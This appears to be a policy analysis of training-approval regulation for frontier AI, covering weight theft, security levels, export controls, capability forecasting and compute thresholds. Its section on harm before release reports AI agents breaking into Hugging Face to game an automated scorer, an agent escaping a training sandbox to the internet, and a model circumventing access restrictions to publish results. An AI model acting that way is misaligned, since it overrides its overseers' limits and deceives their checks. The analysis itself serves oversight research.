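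If officials expect leading state-backed hacking groups to target a planned model, the developer would need SL4 security on RAND's scale. A developer whose data center only reaches SL3 would have to upgrade it, rent a more secure one or plan a less capable model.

Salvador would set similar requirements for everywhere the developer stores the model, every employee credential that gives access to it and the code that interacts with it. Without these requirements, a thief could avoid the well-guarded data center and copy the weights from a backup server.

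He expects developers to forecast carefully, because a forecast that is too high makes them pay for unnecessary security and one that is too low may get the run paused. But a developer that thinks it can explain away a surprise may prefer to forecast low, because the extra security is sure to cost money and the pause might never happen.

The alternative is to wait for evidence of danger before improving security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' voluntary policies, quotes one developer's promise to strengthen the protection of its weights "if and when" it observes that its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. Waiting avoids spending money on a false alarm, but the developer will have a model worth stealing before it has strengthened security.

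### Where the protection can fail

If a forecast is too low, the developer will train a valuable model at a site secured only for a less valuable one. Salvador proposes that officials use the checkpoint tests to catch this, then raise the site's security or, in extreme cases, pause the run. A pause stops the model from improving but does little to prevent theft, because the latest checkpoint is still in a data center that officials now consider too weak. The developer would have to move the weights somewhere safer or take them offline. Upgrading the site may not be an option, since the hardware and building work for the highest security levels can take years and a run takes months.

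Officials also have to predict how capable attackers will be. The jump in hacking ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly that can change. Even if a developer perfectly forecasts its own model, a data center that was secure enough at the start of a training run may not be by the end.

Insiders are a different problem, because even a certified site has to let some people in. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites Anthropic's use of multi-party authorization, which prevents an employee from getting into sensitive systems without another's approval. This makes theft harder for one employee acting alone, but not for two working together. Officials can check such procedures before a training run, but they can't know which employee a foreign government will approach later.

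Keeping the weights in fewer places would help prevent theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining them to a small number of locations, perhaps the data center that trained the model and a few others, and securing them against insiders in a way that another party can verify. Fewer people would then need access, and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit.

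A developer might also let its security lapse once it has permission. Salvador classes this problem as "blurry", meaning nobody can yet tell how serious it is. Inspections would catch some lapses, but the more elaborate the security, the harder it is to check that every part works. He adds that a certificate might deter thieves even if the developer had quietly dropped some measures, because they would still expect to fail. That seems plausible for criminals choosing between targets. But a government with a source inside the company would know about the dropped measures, and attackers with cheap AI agents can try even if they expect to fail.

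Chips could enforce some of the rules after inspectors leave. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses hardware that might prevent anyone from moving a model's weights to unapproved devices. If it worked, it would help against both theft by insiders and security lapses, but regulators can't yet rely on it.

Finally, the application would be useful to a thief, since it shows what to steal, where it is and when it will be most valuable. If one agency held applications from every leading developer, a single breach could expose all of their plans.

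Salvador recommends strict information security at the regulator, limits on how many officials can access a model's weights, and a waiting period before officials can work for a developer. He notes that the FAA holds expensive aircraft designs that are not regularly stolen. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a thief needs a factory to use a stolen aircraft design but only chips to use stolen weights.

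Release approval raises a similar problem, because officials would have full access to the finished model. The voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 already raise it. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes the order's condition that government access be subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk" and other protections. Officials could reduce the danger by reading training plans at the developer's offices without taking copies.

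### Other ways to require security

Training approval is one of several ways to make developers protect their weights. The table compares it with four others.

| Remedy | When it takes effect | What it covers | Can it stop a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training approval | Before each new covered run | The sites, storage and staff access in the application | Yes, before or during the run |
| Standing security duty | When the law comes into force | All of a developer's valuable weights, old and new | Only if officials find a breach and have the power to halt training |
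| Data center certification | Before a site handles a covered model | The site, its networks and its staff | Yes, at an uncertified site |
| Security check at release | When the developer applies for release | Past security, for models the developer wants to release | No |
| Export controls on weights | When the government issues them | Transfers to foreigners by the developer | Not directly, though they can exclude foreign staff or sites |

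A standing security duty has the widest coverage. It would immediately protect models that developers had already finished training, which a training approval law would not. It would also continue after release, when new kinds of theft become possible. Salvador mentions researchers who worked out some of the weights of commercial models just by sending queries through a public interface.

Under a duty, officials may not discover a breach until the training run has started, though they could still have the power to stop it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first tell the government how they protect their training and weights. These requirements could become stricter as AI becomes more capable. Companies would also have to notify the government of frontier training runs, and the government would halt runs that broke set standards.

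An early duty would also give developers more time to secure their systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve. A developer that first learns of the requirement when applying to train a particular model would have far too little time to meet it.

Certifying data centers would keep the most useful part of the veto, since nobody could train a covered model at an insecure site. A developer could start a run at a certified site without waiting for officials to study the model. But it is hard to decide how much security each run needs. The simplest rule would require the same high level for every covered model. Officials would then not have to forecast each run's needs, but developers would overpay to protect models that few thieves want.

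Certification is also harder when a developer spreads one training run over several sites. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires the weights to stay inside isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single building. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network, and must move large transfers between them on encrypted physical media. The standard treats training across distant sites as an open question. If two data centers are each secure but exchange weights constantly during training, a regulator has to certify the connection as well.

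A security check at release burdens developers the least before training, because they need no permission to begin. It can improve security during training only through the threat of refusing release. Suppose a developer expects to earn $3 billion from a model and could improve its security during training for $100 million. The improvement pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a refusal by more than 3.3 percentage points ($100 million / $3 billion).

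Threatening to refuse release approval for a stolen model can backfire. A refusal would leave the thief with a copy while denying the model to the public, including people who might use it to defend themselves. A developer that expected a refusal would also have a reason to hide the theft. Officials should therefore penalize poor security and failure to report a theft, but not refuse approval because of the theft itself.

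Against theft alone, a standing duty combined with data center certification would probably provide most of the protection that training approval offers. Approving each run would also let officials match a site's security more closely to the model's value. That would save developers money on less capable models, but officials would have to trust forecasts of how capable each model will be.

### Export controls and the June letter

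An export control requires a license to send certain goods or technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department placed one on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 12 letter to the company, based on a copy Bloomberg obtained. Anthropic would need an individually reviewed license to export either model or transfer it to a foreign person anywhere, even within the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he cited a law on civilian technology that a rival country's military could use for intelligence.

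According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also barred foreign nationals on the company's own staff. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to ensure it complied. Neither Anthropic nor the administration mentioned stolen weights. Anthropic objected that the method it had seen demonstrated for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that an administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

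The controls lasted less than three weeks. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the government allowed some American companies to use Mythos on June 26. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a second letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if it failed. The outcome was close to a standing security duty for a single company, with an export ban as the penalty.

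Lutnick's public announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the models' "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means a product ends up with someone who is not supposed to have it. Theft would be one example, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it was the reason for the June order.

Export controls do little to stop theft directly, because a thief does not apply for a license. They could help indirectly by stopping a developer from storing weights in a foreign data center, or by requiring good security for a license to do so. They could also keep foreign employees away from the weights, but nationality is a poor predictor of who might steal them, and a developer that suddenly lost those employees might struggle to finish a training run or even keep it secure. The controls would also affect customers.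 Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to evaluate whether they need ways to check the nationality of AI users.

### Models whose weights the developer will publish

The theft argument is much weaker for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. Someone who steals the weights two months before release gets them only two months sooner than everyone else.

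A head start can still matter. If a model is very good at hacking, the developer may want to give defenders of important networks access before everyone else. A theft would give attackers that head start instead. But the damage should usually be less than if the stolen model would otherwise have stayed closed.

Officials can't be sure before training that the developer will publish the weights, because the developer may change its mind or the regulator may refuse permission. Salvador treats open release as a separate deployment setting with its own requirements, and says that tests for open release should consider what people could get the model to do by fine-tuning it. A model might fail those tests and still qualify for release through the developer's own website. Its weights would then need as much protection as any closed model's.

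Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft before release would do $1 billion of damage if the developer later published the weights and $5 billion if it did not. If there is a 20% chance that the weights stay closed, the expected loss is 0.8 × $1 billion + 0.2 × $5 billion = $1.8 billion, far below the $4.6 billion at which training approval broke even in the earlier example. Approval would be worth its cost only if the chance that the weights stay closed were at least about 90%.

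For these models, most of the danger lies in the decision to publish, which nobody can reverse. Release approval addresses that directly.

### A longer wait before release

Release approval could make theft more likely, because developers would have to keep finished weights while officials reviewed them, instead of releasing a model as soon as it was ready. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) already advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow up to 30 days for the government's voluntary review. Mandatory reviews can take much longer. *Certified Safe* reports that the FDA's median review time for new drugs was 11 months in 2022, down from 32.5 months in 1980.

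The table uses the invented figures from the earlier example, four months of training with a 1% monthly risk of theft. During the wait for a decision, the monthly risk stays at 1%, or falls to 0.25% if the law requires better security for finished models.

| Wait for a decision | Chance of theft before release, same security | Chance of theft before release, better security during the wait |
|---|---|---|
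| None | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 1 month | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| 3 months | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| 11 months | 14.0% | 6.5% |

If security doesn't change, a three-month wait adds 2.9 percentage points to the risk of theft. Training approval would cut the risk during the four months of training by about the same amount, from 3.9% to 1.0%. So a release review that adds this wait without improving security could create about as much risk as training review was supposed to remove during training.

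The table probably overstates the risk for a developer that doesn't use its model in-house during the wait. The model has no customers yet, so the developer can keep fewer copies and take them offline between tests. A thief can also steal a closed model after its release, so only part of the risk comes from the wait. But the wait does lengthen the period in which a thief can get a model that nobody can buy, and if employees are using the model, the developer can't keep it offline.

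Officials can shorten the wait by checking test results before the last tests are finished. Salvador wants developers to submit each result as soon as it is ready so that the regulator can do this. A phased law could also require secure storage from the end of training as a condition of applying for release.

A first version of the law with only release approval would also have to require developers to secure or delete refused models. Under Salvador's full process, a model that fails its review would never get a deployment card, so the card's security requirements would not apply to it, but the training authorization would still protect it because it covers storage. Without that authorization, a developer could have a model too dangerous to release and no legal duty to guard it.

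## Harm that occurs before release

A model can do harm before its release without anyone stealing it. This happened several times in 2026, and the best-documented cases come from OpenAI. If such harm is already serious, a law that adds earlier review only when theft becomes more likely may have the wrong trigger.

A model can cause harm before release in three ways. It may damage real systems while its developer trains or tests it. It may misbehave when employees use it for ordinary work. Or the developer may use it to build a successor that inherits its faults.

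### Training and testing

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. On July 8, OpenAI began cybersecurity evaluations with tens of thousands of AI agents, models that can take actions with software tools. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on unreleased models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but by July 11 hundreds of them were doing so.

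Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they broke in mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, hoping to get a passing score anyway.

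The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. They did not examine earlier incidents in training, so their report is better evidence of what the agents did than of how they came to behave that way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged such behavior. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

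Release review would have made little difference. The government's review of GPT-5.6 that summer concerned customer access and did not affect how OpenAI used the model in its own tests.

The September incident happened during training. An agent that should have had only a stored copy of the web reached the public internet on September 20 and used a chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

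The agent's access was limited, so the incident is most useful as evidence about OpenAI's precautions. In its safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, the company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

eWeek reported in August that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which models reached real organizations during evaluations.

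### In-house use

In the months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff were trying out an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, reports that it also misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured.

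In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The benchmark was a public contest whose instructions were to publish results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they reached the restrictions on outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a way past them and then published its results. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it in record-breaking entries.

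That did little damage, but an equally persistent model with access to more sensitive systems could do much more. OpenAI paused staff access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and by July 20 had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

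The case supports some regulation of in-house use, but it also shows why developers need to use their models in-house. OpenAI found the failures because a few employees were using the model under supervision. If it had kept the model from its staff and relied on its existing tests, it might have discovered them only after release.

### Models that help build their successors

In 2024, *Certified Safe* treated use by trusted employees as deployment. The reason for doing so is much stronger now that models do a substantial part of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The share was presumably also below 1% in 2024.

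The ratings behind this estimate came from Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge how much they contributed. A constant bias would affect the level more than the trend, but the bias may have changed as the models did. Even if the true figure for August were half as large, the change over six months would still be big.

A model that leads research can affect its successor through the code it writes, the training data it selects or the experiments it recommends. A fault in its work could therefore persist after the developer stops using the model. Officials reviewing the successor might find the fault, but they would not necessarily know where to look. And if they blocked the first model's release, the developer could still use that model to build the second.

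In-house use could also make development faster than regulators expect. If the 26% figure measured the share of working time, and models did that share instantly, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, and the whole program would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The figure does not itself imply a runaway process. At a share of 80%, the program would go five times as fast. People would still have to supervise the work, which would reduce the gain.

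None of the 2026 incidents described here involved a model passing a serious fault to its successor. This is a reason not to overstate the risk, though such a fault might be hard to trace.

### Which rule would have applied?

The table compares four possible rules. "Continuous supervision" means a legal duty to monitor models throughout training, testing and use, with outside examiners checking that the monitoring works.

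| Event in 2026 | Stage | Release approval | Training approval | Approval of in-house use | Continuous supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model's failures, reported July 20 | Limited staff use and internal tests | Only if release includes staff use | Could set conditions for later use | Yes, but existing tests missed the failures | Yes |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 8–13 | Cybersecurity evaluations | No | Could require secure test environments | Only if testing counts as use | Yes |
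| Internet access, September 20 | Training run | No | Could require secure training environments | No | Yes |

Training approval would have been most likely to help in September. Officials could have withheld approval to start the run until testers had tried to break out of the training environment. They would not have needed a precise forecast of the model's abilities to do this. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company later used its strongest models for this kind of test, and they found further weaknesses, including new routes to the internet.

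But an environment that contains a model at the start of training may not contain it at the end. By August 7, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability, and *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it did. An official who approved the training plan before the run began would have had neither finding. The approval might have been reasonable when given but out of date by the summer.

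*Why we should regulate AI before development*, a paper from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues for intervening before dangerous systems exist. It points out that developers might create a dangerous model by accident, or on purpose for safety research, and then keep it inside the company. It therefore recommends that governments define which systems are too risky to develop and require safety guarantees in advance.

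The same article says that dangerous abilities may stay hidden until a model is in use, and that a capable model might recognize a test and change its behavior. These are good arguments against relying on release review alone, but they also make it harder to see how a developer could guarantee a model's safety before training it. Permission to train based on a forecast of the model's safety would have this problem, though a ban on a clearly defined kind of system might avoid it.

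Continuous supervision applies to all three events because it doesn't depend on choosing the right moment, but it would have to be fast. The agents' first messages in July and the start of the attack were less than three days apart. That is too little time for a government board to meet and study the evidence, so developers would have to do the minute-by-minute monitoring themselves.

In August, OpenAI expanded its monitoring requirements to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models. This is a substantial increase, but unlike a veto, monitoring does not require a developer to wait for permission.

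Harm before release is therefore reason enough to regulate training and testing now, even if theft is still unlikely. It is a weaker reason to require permission for each training run, because the main safeguards against such incidents are secure environments and constant monitoring, and a law could require both without making each run subject to approval.

### OpenAI's own checkpoints

Astra was the first model found to have reached the Critical level, which triggered safeguards during development under OpenAI's earlier policy. The attack on Hugging Face happened weeks before that finding, so the harm occurred before the stronger rules were meant to take effect.

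The company has since divided its safeguards into three stages (research, staff use and release), and a model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. In research, the main protection is containment. Training has no live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also halt a job's output within 35 seconds. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) had reported that a kill switch failed in the September incident.

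OpenAI tests whether a model behaves as intended before staff use it, and monitors it closely afterward. It adds protections against misuse by customers before release. These steps address different risks, which is an argument for two separate reviews. A model might be safe for a few trained employees to use but too easy for a criminal to exploit, or it might refuse every criminal's request but be too unreliable to work unsupervised on the developer's own systems.

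OpenAI has also accepted the principle of checks within a training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The word "continuing" implies that permission to start is not enough. OpenAI calls full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration.

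OpenAI controls all of these checks and can change them. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI would find it harder to restrict a regulator, though the regulator would need similar expertise.

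### Approval before in-house use

A law could make the middle review mandatory. A developer could train a model without permission, subject to rules on security and monitoring, but would need approval before using it inside the company.

Unlike with training approval, officials could test the model during this review, which would also come early enough to cover models that the developer never plans to sell. It therefore seems better suited than training approval or release review to addressing harm from staff use of a model or from its use in building a successor. It would not have prevented the July or September incidents, which happened in tests and training.

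The law would need to define when in-house use begins. This could be when a model first gets access to the company's ordinary systems, or when its work first contributes to another model. Testing inside a sealed environment would not count. A developer might call ordinary research "testing" to avoid the rule, so examiners would have to look at what the model actually did.

Even a careful review would miss rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999^1,000). In 100,000 sessions of ordinary work, the behavior would occur about ten times. Officials could first approve use by a small, closely monitored group, then allow wider use if nothing serious happened. OpenAI restored access to its long-running model in a similar way.

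The main drawback of requiring approval before internal use is delay to research. A developer whose models lead a quarter of its research would lose much more from a month's wait than one that uses them only to draft emails. It would therefore have more reason to press for quick approval and to start using the model before approval is granted. Short deadlines for officials would reduce the delay but leave less time for testing.

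### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, already regulates in-house use without requiring approval. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance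 Framework* in response to this law and to European rules.

These provisions do not let officials stop a developer from using a model in-house. The developer decides what goes into its framework, and the state can seek penalties if the developer breaks it. The statute also counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so many harmful incidents would not qualify.

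Developers must separately report a model that deceives them to defeat their controls if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to bring out that behavior. It is debatable whether this rule would cover the July attack. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill, so the exception might not apply, but the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as deceiving OpenAI.

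*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy. It says California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The reporting schedule may be too slow for that preparation. Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August, a period in which a developer on the standard schedule would have sent the state about two summaries.

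## What a regulator can judge before training, and at what cost

An application to train a model would combine facts that officials can check with predictions that nobody can check until the run is under way. Officials can check the planned amount of computation, which equals the cluster's maximum speed, times the share of that speed it reaches in practice, times the length of the run. For example, a cluster with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), performs 0.4 × 10^20 × 7.8 million = 3.1 × 10^26 operations. Officials would know to question a developer that declared a tenth of that for the same cluster and dates.

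European law already uses estimates of training compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of expecting it to. The guidelines' rationale is that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice must include the estimate and the method behind it. The developer doesn't have to wait for a response before it starts training.

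Officials can also inspect the site and its security, and read the test plan to see which dangers it covers and when each test will happen. They can hold a drill to check the conditions for stopping, which seems worthwhile after the failed kill switch at OpenAI in September. These checks don't require officials to know what the model will be able to do or how it will behave, which they would have to forecast.

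### Why loss is easier to forecast than skill

During training, a developer tracks the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss falls in a regular way as computation increases, and researchers call the pattern a scaling law. A simple version is

loss = E + A / C^α

where C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and A and α are numbers the developer estimates from small runs. If α is 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the removable part of the loss by 11%. The developer fits the curve to cheap runs and extends it to the expensive one.

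A particular skill can be harder to predict than overall loss. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the break-in 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A modest, steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the success rate for the whole break-in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, also notes that researchers can predict overall loss before training, while abrupt transitions break the extrapolation for individual abilities.

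Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, of which hacking or virology may be a tiny part. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites research in which models with nearly identical loss performed substantially differently on tasks. So a developer that changes its data for each new model can't assume that the link between loss and ability in its earlier models still holds.

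### How large the errors are

The most discouraging result comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), who re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, was too noisy, or showed no trend. Results also depended on the details of the experiment, and a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but an erratic one in another's. Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may overcome some of these difficulties.

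Several later studies report much smaller errors, partly because they attempt easier forecasts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) achieved an average error below three percentage points, but only for models with up to 6.7 times the computation of those used to fit its curves. It also excluded runs that scored close to chance from the fitting. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found forecasts useful on its benchmark if the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation.

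Low scores are a particular problem for safety, because a regulator most wants warning of dangerous skills that small models lack. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found a way to get information from models that would otherwise score near zero. They showed each model part of a worked solution, measured how its score rose with the size of the hint, and fitted one curve that predicted the score from both hint size and computation. They then set the hint size to zero to forecast how a larger model would score without help.

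In one test, researchers used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast how a model trained with a thousand times as many would do on grade-school math problems. The large model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 points. A forecast from an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three sets of questions, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. But the main method requires showing the models correct solutions, and for a new kind of cyberattack there may not be any.

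A regulator might settle for an upper limit on a model's test scores instead of a precise forecast. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of computation. They set limits from older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models above the limit was within two percentage points of the expected 2%. In math, the limit kept rising as methods improved. They checked only amounts of computation that the older models had covered, whereas a regulator would care most about runs larger than any before.

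*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of forecasting AI agents' test results, using past data from 38 models. The best method used a model's release date to predict a general ability score, then used that score to predict test results. Its typical error was about 8 points, compared with 12 for a forecast made directly from training computation. Since a later release date does not itself improve a model, this result suggests that much of the progress comes from factors that computation alone does not capture.

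Pimpale and colleagues also found that the software around a model can matter more than any of these errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of a set of programming tasks with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. Anyone making a forecast before training would have to state which tools they assumed.

These errors would have a large effect on a veto. Suppose a regulator refuses any run whose model it expects to score above 60% on a hacking test, and its forecast errors follow a bell curve with no bias. With a typical error of 8 points, it would wrongly refuse about 27% of models that would have scored 55%, and wrongly allow the same share of those that would have scored 65%. With a median error of 21 points, both figures would be about 44%, which is close to chance. The 8-point forecast is reliable only for models far from the limit. Using it, the regulator would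 refuse fewer than 1% of models that would have scored 40%.

A model's behavior is even harder to judge before training than its capabilities. A test can measure whether a model can break into a network, but whether it will try without being asked depends on its training in ways that developers do not yet understand well. OpenAI's existing tests missed the misbehavior of its long-running model even though the model had already been trained and could be tested.

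### How checkpoint estimates would work

Because forecasts are unreliable, Salvador proposes to keep correcting them. *Certified Safe* has the developer convert its planned computation into an expected loss at each checkpoint, then convert that loss into expected test scores. The developer adds a tolerance range to each score and explains its reasoning to the regulator. A developer with an unusual design can start with wider ranges and narrow them during the run.

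Before testing a checkpoint, the developer fine-tunes it so that the test shows what it can really do. Tests that need few resources are run very often, and the full set less often. If a score falls outside its forecast range, the developer must revise its later forecasts. It doesn't have to explain the unexpected score, since that may be impossible, but it can regain the regulator's confidence if the revised forecasts prove correct. If the revised forecasts predict a much stronger model, the developer must meet stricter safety and security requirements. The board can pause the run if it would have been unlikely to authorize the revised plan.

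In an invented example, a developer plans a twelve-week training run and forecasts the new model's scores on 200 hacking tasks. The best existing model solves 40% of them, and the developer's safeguards can handle a model that solves up to 60%. After four weeks, the new model solves 42%.

| Share of run completed | Original forecast | Tolerance range | Actual score | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
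| One third | 20% | 14–26% | 42% | – |
| Two thirds | 35% | 28–42% | – | 61% |
| All | 45% | 35–55% | – | 70% |

With 200 tasks, chance alone would usually move a score of 20% by less than 6 points, so a 22-point surprise needs another explanation. Officials might first check whether the tasks had leaked into the training data. If they had not, the developer could revise its forecast by applying the growth it originally expected to the measured result. It had forecast that the odds of solving a task would rise from 0.25 at the first checkpoint to 0.82 at the end, a factor of 3.3. The odds are already 0.72, so the same growth would bring them to about 2.4, a score of 70%.

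That is above the 60% the safeguards can handle, and the model has already overtaken the best in the world with two thirds of the run to go. The board could pause training until the developer strengthens its safeguards, or let the run continue to just short of the two-thirds point, where the revised forecast reaches 60%, and decide then.

The original forecast was badly wrong, but it was still useful because officials could use it to judge what would count as a surprise. They needed the power to stop the run once it had started more than the power to prevent it from starting. The procedure would fail if the tests did not cover the dangerous skill, or if the skill appeared between two full sets of tests.

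### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

As training methods and data improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations covers a smaller share of the models with that ability.

The pace of improvement is uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that put it at two to six times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate. For each rate, the table shows how many operations would be needed after three years to reach an ability that first took 10^26, and how long the cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would take at full speed.

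| Improvement per year | Computation needed after three years | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 11.6 days |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 35 hours |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 77 minutes |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 17 minutes |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 5 seconds |

The last row probably overstates what a small developer could do alone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes that help large runs much more than small ones. Ho thinks much of the rest comes from better data, including data generated by stronger models. A low-budget imitator would therefore benefit less than the headline figure implies, or would depend on a frontier model that already exists.

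The right threshold depends on its purpose. If officials want to cover everyone who could train a dangerous model, they have to keep lowering it, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute rules would eventually become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model. If they want to protect models worth stealing, they mainly need to cover the leading developers, and a relative threshold might work better. It could cover any training run that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, so the threshold would rise quickly and the number of applications would stay small.

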